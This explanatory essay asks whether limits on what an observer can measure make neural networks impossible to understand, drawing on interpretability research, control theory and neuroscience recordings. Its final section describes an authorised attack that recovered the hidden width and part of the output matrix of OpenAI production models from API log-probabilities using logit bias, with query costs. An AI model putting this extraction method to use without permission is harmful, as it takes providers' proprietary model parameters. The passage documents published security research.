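# Whether an observer's measuring capacity limits how well a neural network can be understood

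## The question, and what an observer of a neural network can measure

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its makers lay out the arithmetic, but nobody writes down the rules the network follows, because a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, does this by studying the network's internal computations.

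Work on understanding neural networks has gone slowly, and researchers disagree about why. Some think nobody will ever fully understand a large network because it has more dimensions or more complexity than any observer can take in, whether that observer is a person, a measuring method, or another AI system. Others think the tools are poor and will improve. If the tools are the problem, it makes sense to fund better ones. If large networks are beyond any observer's capacity, developers who want systems that people can follow would have to build them differently or rely on safeguards that don't require understanding how the network works inside.

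### The two positions

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, said at a Future of Life Institute talk in October 2024 that he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He called the reasons fundamental, although he said researchers might pick up some interesting clues. The Spanish technology site Xataka reported the remark. Bengio put his hope instead in getting AI systems to reach their answers by a process that breaks down into parts people can interpret. His pessimism therefore seems to concern networks as training now produces them, and to leave room for systems of another design.

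This claim is stronger than saying that people do not currently understand neural networks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say that people do not understand how neural networks work. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents his statement as the conventional view. Someone can agree with Gao and still expect a solution within ten years. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* comes closer to Bengio's view. Its author recalls writing in 2024 that networks may never be perfectly explainable, at least in a way that satisfies human rationality, which places part of the limit in the person seeking the explanation.

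Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, took the opposite view in October 2026, arguing that networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination. Hindustan Times reported his argument in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. It also reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that an account of what single neurons do could guarantee a complete picture.

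Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a different kind of reply in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that researchers can measure a neural network exactly and as often as they like. On this view, any obstacle to understanding the network is not the imprecise or incomplete measurement that limits other sciences. How much this reply settles depends on what there is to measure.

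### Weights, activations and features

Most networks consist of layers, and each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer as its input. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges places the limit of present knowledge at about this point. People understand the mathematics of making a network, since somebody has to write the code for it. That mathematics consists of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The numbers in these tables are the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards.

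Suppose a neuron, one unit in a layer, receives the numbers 3 and 4 from the layer below, and its weights for them are 2 and −1. The neuron multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A common next step replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron passes on 2. This 2 is an activation, a number the network computes while processing an input. A different input can give a different activation with the same weights.

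The list of a layer's activations is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer then computes one vector for each token. The internal state is all the activations in all the layers on a given input.

Researchers usually study activations to learn which properties of the input the network represents, such as that a passage is in French or that a sentence is a question. A property represented this way is called a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers can't see either directly and have to posit them to explain what they do see.

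Many researchers model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. Suppose a layer has two activations and the feature "French" lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input that produces the vector (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along that direction, while an input that produces (4, −3) scores 0. This weighted sum is a decoder, a function that recovers feature values from activations. A decoder class is a family of such functions, and the simplest one in common use contains all the linear maps, which are weighted sums like this one. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions overlap and the score for one feature is partly affected by others.

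A probe is a decoder that a researcher has trained on labelled examples to read one named property. She collects activations from a thousand French and a thousand English passages, fits the weighted sum that best separates them, and tries it on passages that the probe has not met. Success shows that the information is present in the layer. It doesn't show that the network does anything with it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore set a higher bar before they call a pattern of activations a representation. Following an earlier proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they ask for three things:

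- *Information.* The activations carry enough information about the property for someone to train a successful probe on them.
- *Use.* If someone removes that information from the activations, the network gets worse at tasks that depend on it.
- *Misrepresentation.* If someone copies the relevant activations in from an input that has the property, the network becomes more likely to treat the present input as having it too, wrongly.

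The last two conditions require an observer who can interfere with the network as well as watch it, which researchers routinely do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how they record the activations of certain components on one prompt and insert them while the model is processing another, which has helped them locate where a model stores particular facts. The article also reports that experimenters can sometimes change a model's information about a concept by editing one place, even when they have strong evidence that the model stores the concept in another. An exact intervention can therefore still lead researchers to a wrong conclusion.

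An observer's measurement capacity includes how many quantities it can read, how precisely it reads them, which computations it can run on the readings, and how long a final description it can use.

### How far exact measurement goes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that interpretability researchers avoid the measurement limits that natural scientists usually face. A neuroscientist with electrodes in a brain records a small fraction of its cells, with noise, and cannot replay the same moment. A neural network is a deterministic function, and the researcher has its weights and architecture, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene at any point to arbitrarily high precision. The observations are "exactly precise" and the experiments "perfectly reproducible". They suggest that a physicist would need perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and forces, and the ability to measure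 and move each atom at will, to be in the same position.

The comparison holds only for an observer who has the weights. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet gets back text, perhaps with some probabilities, so access is an obstacle for them. A smaller problem is that graphics processors round their numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the last digits from one run to the next. Engineers can remove this difference by fixing the order, so it is a clear case of an instrument limit, meaning a limit that more data, more computing power or better tools would remove.

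Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it striking that neural networks remain hard to understand even though they can be measured perfectly. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing a machine that processes information: what the computation is for, which algorithm performs it on which representations, and how the hardware carries the algorithm out. They say that people know essentially everything there is to know formally about the hardware and the matrix multiplications. What people don't know begins one level up, with which algorithm those multiplications implement.

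In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee uses logic to identify the same gap. An explanation answers "why?" by going from the input to the conclusion in steps that each obey a rule. A computer does this whenever it runs a network, so a complete record of the run ought to count as an explanation, but Lee says that a record of billions or trillions of arithmetic operations would satisfy no human being. Exact measurement thus rules out bad instruments as a ground for Bengio's claim, but the observer may still have all the numbers and be unable to use them.

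### The argument from complexity

This idea is older than modern AI. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that any apparatus that classifies things must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. He inferred that a human brain can never explain its own operations in full detail, because it would have to be more complex than itself, though he allowed that people might grasp the general principle on which a brain works. The pessimistic argument about neural networks applies roughly the same reasoning to a person or a smaller network trying to understand a large one.

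W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, expressed a related idea about control mathematically in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety applies to a regulator that meets each of D possible disturbances with one of R possible responses. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any single response, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there will be at least 4 outcomes, and the regulator would need at least 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

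Ashby's law applies only when the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, which weakens its application to AI. An off switch leads to the same outcome whatever the disturbance was, so one crude response can replace many precise ones. The law constrains an overseer who wants to make a different correction for each of a network's internal states, but it doesn't imply that an overseer who wants to prevent a few bad outcomes needs as much variety as the network has.

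These arguments prove only a simple counting limit. A memory of M bits has 2<sup>M</sup> different settings, so if everything the observer retains about a system has to fit into that memory, the observer can tell apart at most 2<sup>M</sup> states of the system at once. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 states, but if the system has 1,025, at least two of them will leave the observer with the same record, however the observer is designed.

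The bound depends largely on the words "at once". People can keep only a handful of items in mind at a time, but they can design processors with billions of transistors because they store the design in files and look at one part at a time. When a person uses outside memory, the bound applies to the person and the files together, and storage is cheap.

An observer who can read only a thousand activations at once can also run the same input again and read the next thousand, since the network gives the same activations each time. Some questions can be answered this way with very little memory. To find the largest activation among millions, the observer only has to remember two numbers, the largest so far and the current one.

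The most important omission is compression. Any system that is not purely random has regularities in its behaviour, so it can be described more briefly than by listing its states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose position at every moment can be calculated from the equation of motion and the starting conditions, without an endless table of positions. Because of such regularities, a system's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities that describe the states it actually visits, may also be far below its number of units.

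Whether the count is a problem depends on how much regularity a trained network has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are hopeful because the world has structure, the training data inherit some of it, and a network that copes well with new inputs must have captured some of it too. A network trained on scrambled data, however, may memorise its examples and never generalise. Real language models presumably do some of both, generalising the rules of grammar but memorising facts that follow no rule, such as the birthdays of ten thousand politicians. A full account of a model that has memorised those birthdays has to list them, which is tedious but not hard to understand.

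Another version of the argument replaces memory with verification. Suppose that a correct explanation of some system exists, but that compressing, communicating and verifying it would take more resources than a given class of observers has. Those observers could not obtain the explanation, nor could they distinguish two rival theories that differ only in ways they lack the resources to test. A more capable observer might be able to. This version avoids the fixation on raw states because its limit depends on both the system and the observer. But it assumes that the resources needed to verify what AI systems do will grow faster than people's capacity to verify it, which cannot be settled by counting states. If auditing methods keep pace with the systems, the argument fails.

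### An example: 81,920 bits per token

Counting raw bits can be very misleading, as a mid-sized language model shows. If a layer is 5,120 activations wide and stores each activation in 16 bits, it holds 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 bits per token. For a 100-token prompt, that is 8,192,000 bits, or about a megabyte, and a model with 64 such layers holds about 65 megabytes. No person can take in that many numbers, so the raw count seems to support Hayek.

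If a model's vocabulary, the list of all the tokens it can receive, has about 152,000 entries, picking one takes log<sub>2</sub>(152,000) ≈ 17.2 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore carries at most about 1,720 bits, or 215 bytes. It carries that much only if every token is equally likely at every position, and ordinary text is much more predictable.

When the model's weights are fixed, its activations depend only on the prompt. Prompts of 100 tokens can therefore produce at most about 2<sup>1,720</sup> internal states. The bits of one layer could form 2<sup>8,192,000</sup> patterns, so almost none of those patterns occur for such prompts.

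An observer with full access can therefore delete the 65 megabytes and recover them by running the model again. This also works for text that the model generates by random sampling, provided the observer records the tokens, because each sampled token becomes part of the input. Engineers call a system observable if its full state can be worked out from measurements of it. By that standard, a language model with published weights is about as observable as a complicated system can be, because an observer who has the weights can compute its state from the prompt. The weights take up 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion of them at 16 bits each, but the observer needs only one copy for all prompts.

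An observer with less access can still face a real bound. Suppose it sees only this layer's vector at the last token, and not the prompt. That vector has 81,920 bits, which is enough to give every prompt of up to about 4,760 tokens its own pattern. If longer prompts are allowed, there are more prompts than patterns, so some different prompts must produce the same vector, and no decoder can use that vector alone to tell them apart. The bound doesn't apply to an observer who can also see the vectors for the earlier tokens.

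An observer with full access can obtain the network's state, but still has to interpret it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an explanation as a compression in terms that the interpreter can work with. A zip file is also a compression, but it doesn't help anyone understand the contents. The best explanation therefore depends on the concepts and expectations that the interpreter starts with, and on what she wants the explanation for. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a more exact account than someone who only wants to monitor the system or nudge it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people never interpret a network as such, only a network at a given scale of precision. At the highest precision, the account would reproduce a lot of noise along with the part worth knowing.

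The exact-measurement reply is only partly right. Its premise is true for observers who have the weights, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need to assume that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they learn to generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. Bengio's claim, on its natural reading, denies the principle, and perfect measurements are compatible with either position.

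### What a fundamental limit has to specify

To say that networks are "too complex" for us is to make a claim that nobody can prove or refute as it stands. A fundamental limit, in the sense that matters here, is a limit that holds for every observer in a stated class, whatever tools that observer builds within the class. Its author has to name a class of systems S, a class of observers O, and an error ε greater than zero, and then show that

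for every observer o in O there is a system s in S such that error(o, s) ≥ ε.

A small case shows what each part does. Let a layer have three activations a, b and c, and let the observer read only two numbers, a + b and b + c. The state (0, 0, 0) gives the readings 0 and 0. So does the state (1, −1, 1). The distance between the two states is √3, about 1.73, so any single guess that the observer makes after reading two zeros lies at least 0.87 away from one of them. A faster computer won't help, and neither will a year of further readings of the same two sums. (Here S consists of the possible states of the layer, O of everyone who is confined to the two readings, and ε is 0.87.)

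Both classes matter to the result. If the observer can also read b, the error drops to zero. If it keeps its original readings but knows that the layer's states always have the form (t, 2t, 0), the first reading is 3t, which is enough to determine the state. A theorem about all possible networks may therefore have little bearing on trained networks, which are a small and unusual subset. When someone cites an impossibility result against interpretability, the first thing to check is usually whether it holds for trained networks.

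The error must also be defined, and the definition can determine whether an observer's capacity limits understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over the inputs in question. An observer could have no error by the first standard and still fail the second. In the remark that Xataka reports, Bengio specifies neither a standard nor a class of observers, so his claim is better treated as a set of possible theorems, some of which may be true.

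The members of the family differ in what the observer runs short of.

- *Channels.* The observer reads too few quantities, like the one above with its two sums. More electrodes, or access to the weights, would help if anyone can get them.
- *Decoding power.* The readings contain the answer, but no function in the observer's decoder class extracts it. A linear probe may fail where a more flexible decoder succeeds, although a very flexible one may work out the property for itself, in which case its success says less about the network.
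- *Computing time.* A procedure for finding the answer exists and takes too long. The search for a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour, can run into this, because the number of candidate parts grows exponentially with the number of components.
- *Description length.* The observer has the answer and it is too long to use. Lee's record of trillions of operations is the extreme case: every channel is open, the decoding is trivial, the computer has already done the work, and a human reader still has nothing that she would call an explanation.

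## Recording a few hundred neurons from a brain

Neuroscientists can record a far smaller share of a network than researchers who study artificial ones. A typical experiment records a few hundred neurons from a circuit of between a million and a billion. According to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021), the number of neurons that experimenters can record at once has doubled roughly every 7.4 years. Experimenters have recorded whole brains at single-cell resolution only in small, transparent animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish. If the trend continues, they will be able to do the same in mice between two decades and a century from now.

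Experimenters nevertheless draw conclusions about whole circuits from these samples. Whether those conclusions are justified depends on whether a few measurements are enough to determine the state of a large system. Engineers and mathematicians had studied that question long before anyone could record a hundred neurons.

### Observability

The engineer Rudolf Kalman answered the question around 1960 for linear systems, in which the next value of each variable is a weighted sum of the present values. Take a system of two variables, and let a prime mark the value at the next time step:

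x<sub>1</sub>′ = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>
x<sub>2</sub>′ = x<sub>2</sub>

An observer who reads only x<sub>1</sub> gets 3 and then 5. The second reading is the first plus x<sub>2</sub>, so x<sub>2</sub> must be 2, and she knows the full state after two readings. Another observer reads only x<sub>2</sub> and gets 2 every time. Since x<sub>1</sub> never influences x<sub>2</sub>, his readings are consistent with any value of x<sub>1</sub>. Both observers have one channel of the same quality, but only the first can work out the state, so it matters what an observer measures as well as how much.

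Kalman's rank test decides such cases in general. It applies to a system x′ = Ax, where A is the table of weights, with readings y = Cx, where C describes how the sensor combines the variables. Successive readings are Cx, CAx, CA<sup>2</sup>x, and so on. For a system with n variables, the rows C, CA, …, CA<sup>n−1</sup> are stacked into one matrix. The observer can recover the state if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. Readings after the first n never help, because A<sup>n</sup> is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A. In the example, reading x<sub>1</sub> gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the rank is 2. Reading x<sub>2</sub> gives (0, 1) twice, so the rank is 1.

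This limit is fundamental for observers who can read only x<sub>2</sub>, but those who can move the sensor can avoid it. By this test, one well-placed sensor may be enough even for a system of a million variables, provided that the observer knows A and makes a million readings without error.

That last proviso is a strong assumption. Suppose the sensor on x<sub>2</sub> also picks up a little of x<sub>1</sub>, so that it reads 0.001x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. The rank rises to 2 and the system is now observable, but solving for x<sub>1</sub> can multiply the errors in the readings by about two million. The rank test shows only whether the system is observable, so an observer with a real instrument also has to work out how much the noise will be amplified.

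### Takens's theorem

Nobody has the equations of a brain, and they are certainly not linear. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens published a theorem that doesn't require the observer to know the equations. It concerns a smooth, deterministic system whose states stay on a smooth, bounded set of dimension d. The observer reads a single quantity y at regular intervals of length τ and keeps the latest 2d + 1 readings as a list:

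(y(t), y(t − τ), …, y(t − 2dτ)).

Takens proved that, for a generic system and a generic measurement, different states give different lists, and that the set of lists is a copy of the set of states up to a smooth change of coordinates, which may stretch or bend the copy.

A pendulum that swings without friction moves around a closed loop of states, so d = 1 and three readings are enough. One reading is not enough because the pendulum passes through most angles twice, once in each direction. With an earlier reading as well, the observer can tell which way it is moving. Two readings are enough for the pendulum, but the general number is 2d + 1 because a more tangled loop may cross itself in two dimensions, and the two states at a crossing then share the same readings. In three dimensions a small shift separates the strands, and the same is true of d-dimensional sets in a space of 2d + 1 dimensions.

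"Generic" means that exceptions exist but an arbitrarily small change removes them. Reading x<sub>2</sub> in the earlier example is one exception, and photographing the pendulum exactly once per swing, which produces the same picture every time, is another. The theorem also assumes that the readings contain no noise and that nothing outside the system acts on it. A patch of cortex breaks both assumptions, since its neurons fire irregularly and receive signals from the rest of the brain.

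Even without noise, the method becomes impractical when d is large, because the observer has to collect enough lists to see the shape they form. Covering a d-dimensional set at ten steps per dimension takes about 10<sup>d</sup> lists, which is a thousand for d = 3 and ten billion for d = 10. Collecting ten billion lists at ten independent samples a second would take 32 years, and each list would have 21 readings, all with some error.

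The number of readings Takens's theorem requires depends on d, the dimension of the set the system's states stay on, and not on how many parts the system has. A small sample of neurons might therefore be enough if the activity of a large circuit stays on a low-dimensional set.

### Neuronal task complexity

Surya Ganguli, a theoretician at Stanford, and his collaborators turned this hope into a theory of neural recording. Gao and Ganguli outlined it in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (2015). In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017), Gao, Trautmann and colleagues gave the proofs and tested the predictions on recordings from monkeys. They started from their finding that, across 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, the activity of the recorded neurons varied along far fewer directions than there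 were neurons.

To count directions, they treat the firing rates of M neurons at one moment as a point in an M-dimensional space. Principal components analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, with a variance μ<sub>i</sub> along each. The participation ratio then turns the variances into a dimension:

D = (Σμ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Σμ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>.

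Three equal variances give D = 3, and a single non-zero variance gives D = 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give D = 36/18 = 2.

D can be larger than the intrinsic dimension. One angle specifies a point on a ring, but the ring itself spans at least two linear dimensions, and a twisted ring can span many more. An essay in The Transmitter illustrates the difference with a printed article folded into a paper crane. Principal components analysis would reveal the three-dimensional crane, but reading the text would require unfolding it into a two-dimensional sheet.

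Gao and colleagues asked how many linear dimensions neural activity can span during a task. In their main example, a monkey repeatedly reaches for a target, taking about T = 600 milliseconds each time, and the experimenters average each neuron's firing rate across the repetitions. Over time, these averages trace a path through the space of firing rates. The path can't turn abruptly, because the pattern of activity takes a certain time τ, its correlation time, to change appreciably. The number of dimensions the path can span is therefore at most proportional to T/τ.

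If the monkey reaches in different directions, the angle of the reach is a second task variable. It has a range of 2π radians, and reaches whose angles differ by less than a correlation length Δ produce similar activity. Exploring both variables independently would give the largest possible number of directions, so the two limits multiply. For K task variables with ranges L<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>K</sub> and correlation lengths λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>K</sub>, the neuronal task complexity is

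NTC = C × (L<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>1</sub>) × … × (L<sub>K</sub>/λ<sub>K</sub>),

where C is (2/π)<sup>K/2</sup> in the reaching tasks. The theorem is that D ≤ min(M, NTC). The ranges describe the task, while the correlation lengths have to come from the neural data.

The recordings came from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, that reached in eight directions. For monkey H the formula gives (2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) ≈ 10.5.

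| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded, M | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation time, τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length in angle, Δ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Neuronal task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimension, D | 7.1 | 4.6 |

An experimenter can use these numbers to decide what to do next. If D were close to M and far below the NTC, she should record more neurons. If D were far below both, something in the circuit itself would have to be limiting the activity. In the monkeys, D was close to the NTC and far below M, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the task's simplicity and the activity's smoothness were enough to explain the low dimension. This explanation fits monkey G less well, because its measured dimension is only about half the NTC.

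According to the theory, if the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, recording all 500 million or so neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not raise the dimension above 10.5 in monkey H or 8.6 in monkey G. Gao and colleagues couldn't add neurons, so they tested the effect of discarding some. Dropping two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, left the dimension almost unchanged. When they cut the reaches into segments of between 100 and 600 milliseconds, the dimension rose with segment length, as the theory predicts.

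### How many neurons are enough

An observer can get the number of dimensions right and still have the wrong shape. To find out how many neurons an observer must record to preserve the shape, Gao and colleagues likened a recording to a shadow of the circuit's full activity. Suppose a circuit has three neurons, and its activity traces a gently curving path that involves all of them. Recording any two neurons projects the path onto a plane, and the shadow looks much like the original. But if the path runs almost entirely along the axis of neuron 2, an observer who happens to record neurons 1 and 3 will miss nearly everything, like the observer in Kalman's example who read the wrong variable.

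When the activity has no special alignment with single neurons, recording M neurons at random distorts its shape about as much as taking M random weighted sums of all N neurons in the circuit. Mathematicians already had theorems about such random projections. Let ε be the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points on the path or surface. To keep the error within ε with high probability, it is enough to record about

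M = (K/ε<sup>2</sup>) × (c<sub>1</sub> log NTC + c<sub>2</sub> log N + c<sub>3</sub>)

neurons, where c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and c<sub>3</sub> are fixed constants. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of neurons. The size of the circuit hardly matters, because going from a million neurons to a billion multiplies log N by only 1.5. For a harder task, in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere around its shoulder, Gao and colleagues estimated an NTC of 25.4 and calculated that about 300 neurons would keep all distances within 20 per cent.

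They tested the formula by taking random subsets of the recorded neurons and measuring the distortion. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy rose with the logarithm of the length of the path, as predicted, and random subsets did about as well as random weighted sums. However, the test measured distortion against the path through all 109 or 42 recorded neurons, so extending the result to the whole motor cortex still depends on the assumption that the other neurons are similar.

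Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if a region arranged its neurons by function, so that electrodes in a new place picked up a different code, or if it contained several types of cell. If experimenters record from several regions, the theory applies to each one separately. It best suits areas such as the prefrontal and motor cortex, where most neurons respond to a mixture of task variables. This mixing helps an observer recover the collective path, but it also makes Gao and colleagues doubt that explaining what each neuron does is a sensible goal in these areas. Under the theory, an observer can therefore expect to recover the shape of the activity, which is much less than a full account of the circuit.

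Averaging over repetitions also removes whatever differs from one trial to the next, such as the animal's attention. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli analysed a simplified case in which noisy responses to P stimuli lie near a flat subspace of K dimensions. Roughly, the observer needs M, P and SNR × √(MP) each to be larger than K, where SNR is a single neuron's signal-to-noise ratio. With K = 20 and an SNR of 0.5, for example, MP has to exceed 1,600, so 50 neurons and 33 stimuli would be enough, as would 25 neurons and 65 stimuli. Within limits, then, an experimenter can make up for having fewer electrodes by recording for longer, as Takens's observer does with a single channel.

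### Random networks and short recordings

Many neuroscientists have taken low dimension as a sign that evolution or learning has wired a circuit in a special way. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman challenged this inference in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (May 2026), using the same monkey data. They modelled a network of 800 neurons with independent random connection strengths that average zero, and gave each neuron a constant random external input. Then they calculated the dimension an experimenter would measure in a recording of limited length.

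For recordings longer than the correlation time, the random network produced dimensions as low as those in the monkeys. It didn't match the data for shorter recordings, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mismatch to details of single neurons that their model leaves out. They also warn that the agreement occurs partly where their approximations are weakest, at strong inputs that nearly suppress the network's own fluctuations.

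They attribute the match to the recordings being too short. A reach lasts about a second and the correlation time in the cortex is often about 100 milliseconds, so the activity can take up only about ten independent patterns. In that window the dimensions that the model allows span a range of only about three, and even a population of independent neurons would have only a slightly higher dimension, so almost any wiring would match the recordings. An experimenter would have to record for much longer than N correlation times, where N is the number of neurons, under constant conditions to measure the activity's long-run dimension. With 800 neurons that means much longer than 80 seconds, and few behaviours stay constant for that long.

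This result does not contradict Gao and colleagues' theorem and in some ways supports it. They had shown that a random smooth surface, with no other structure, reaches the full NTC. An experimenter who finds a dimension close to the bound has therefore learned about the task and the smoothness of the activity, but very little about the circuit. In Zhao and colleagues' random network, the long-run dimension is a fixed fraction of the number of neurons, so the activity is potentially rich and looks simple only because the recording lasts one second. Zhao and colleagues suggest better tests, such as comparing the directions in which activity fluctuates under two conditions, which in their model depend more strongly on the network than the dimension does.

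### Does the dimension grow with more neurons?

There is also evidence against the claim that recording more neurons would add nothing. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, recorded small groups of neurons in the taste cortex of alert rats. They found that the dimension of the activity grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the group, and grew faster between trials than just after the rat tasted something.

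Linear growth in a small sample doesn't imply growth without end, as Mazzucato and colleagues also showed. If every pair of neurons has the same correlation ρ and all have equal variance, the dimension of N neurons is

D = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ<sup>2</sup>),

which can never exceed 1/ρ<sup>2</sup>. For ρ = 0.1 the ceiling is 100. Ten neurons give a dimension of 9.2, which looks like one new dimension per neuron, but a hundred give only 50 and a thousand give 91. The rat recordings had 167 usable neurons in 27 groups, or about six per group, so they could hardly have revealed a ceiling of that size.

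Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, looked for the ceiling in mice. They recorded 125 to 520 neurons at a time across the visual cortex while the animals sat or ran in front of a blank grey screen. The dimension rose ever more slowly with the number of neurons and, by extrapolation, levelled off at a few thousand. They attribute the ceiling mostly to the spread of the correlations between neurons. Positive and negative correlations may nearly cancel on average, but each constrains the activity, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. As a check, they imaged up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex and predicted the dimension of the large samples from random subsets of 275. On average, the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction.

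On this evidence, a few hundred neurons are too few to reach the ceiling on dimension but enough to estimate it, at least within a local circuit. Across the whole cortex, there may be no ceiling. When experimenters imaged up to a million neurons in mice, dimension kept growing with the number of neurons. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions that tracked the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over more and more groups of neurons with no immediate link to behaviour or to anything the animal sensed.

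This shows how much averages over repeated trials of a controlled task can leave out. It doesn't refute the bound that Gao and colleagues proved, which concerns such averages and which they extend to unrecorded neurons only within one fairly uniform region. An experimenter who wants to know how the motor cortex organises a reach may be able to ignore the remaining dimensions, but one who wants to know everything the mouse's brain is doing can't, and would learn more with a better instrument.

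### Which number to compare with the observer's channels

The number of recorded neurons is best compared with the intrinsic dimension of the activity during the task, which in the reaching experiments is two, for time and angle. The NTC and the permitted error then determine how many channels per dimension the observer needs. By that measure, a few hundred neurons are often plenty. The argument that no observer could understand a large network relies instead on comparisons like 109 recorded neurons against 500 million, which makes the study of motor cortex look hopeless.

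But these numbers depend on the task as well as the circuit. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli says that dimensionality reflects both the complexity of the task and the way the brain encodes it. If an experimenter gives a complicated system a simple task, its activity will look simple no matter how many electrodes she adds. She would have to make the task more complex, and then she might also need more electrodes.

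Researchers with full access to an artificial network can record every unit, but their choice of inputs still limits what they can find. Gao and colleagues show that for a finite set of P stimuli, the NTC is P. If a researcher runs 50 prompts through a language model and takes one vector per prompt from a layer 5,120 activations wide, she will find at most 50 dimensions, however many the layer uses on other text.

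## Seeing only the outputs of a language model

People who use a commercial language model over the internet see only its outputs. They are like a neuroscientist with a few hundred electrodes, except that all their measurements come from one end of the network. However, they can send as many prompts as they can pay for, and the last step of the computation is simple enough to work backwards through part of it.

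### What the scores reveal

A language model's last layer produces a vector for the latest token, usually several thousand numbers long. The model multiplies this vector by the output matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a weighted sum, which is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and let the rows of the output matrix be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

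| Prompt | Last hidden vector | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7, −1) |

An outside observer sees only the last column. She gets four numbers per prompt, but the third is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. The scores for C are the scores for A plus the scores for B, and the scores for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of the scores for A and B. She can conclude that the hidden vector contains two numbers without seeing it.

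The same reasoning works for real models because their vocabularies are much larger than their widths. The observer collects more score vectors than the layer is wide and counts how many are linearly independent. Rounding errors make an exact count unreliable, so she uses singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in the data by size, and looks for a sharp drop in size. Softmax removes little information, because the probabilities determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) explain in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

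### Recovering part of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's score. Suppose the observer adds 100 to an unlikely token's score, and the interface then reports a log-probability of about 0 for that token and −97 for the token that is normally most likely. The first token's score is now 97 higher than the second's, so without the bias it would be 3 lower. One query can measure four tokens this way.

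| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finding the width is cheaper than finding the output matrix because it requires scores for only slightly more tokens than the layer is wide, rather than for the whole vocabulary.

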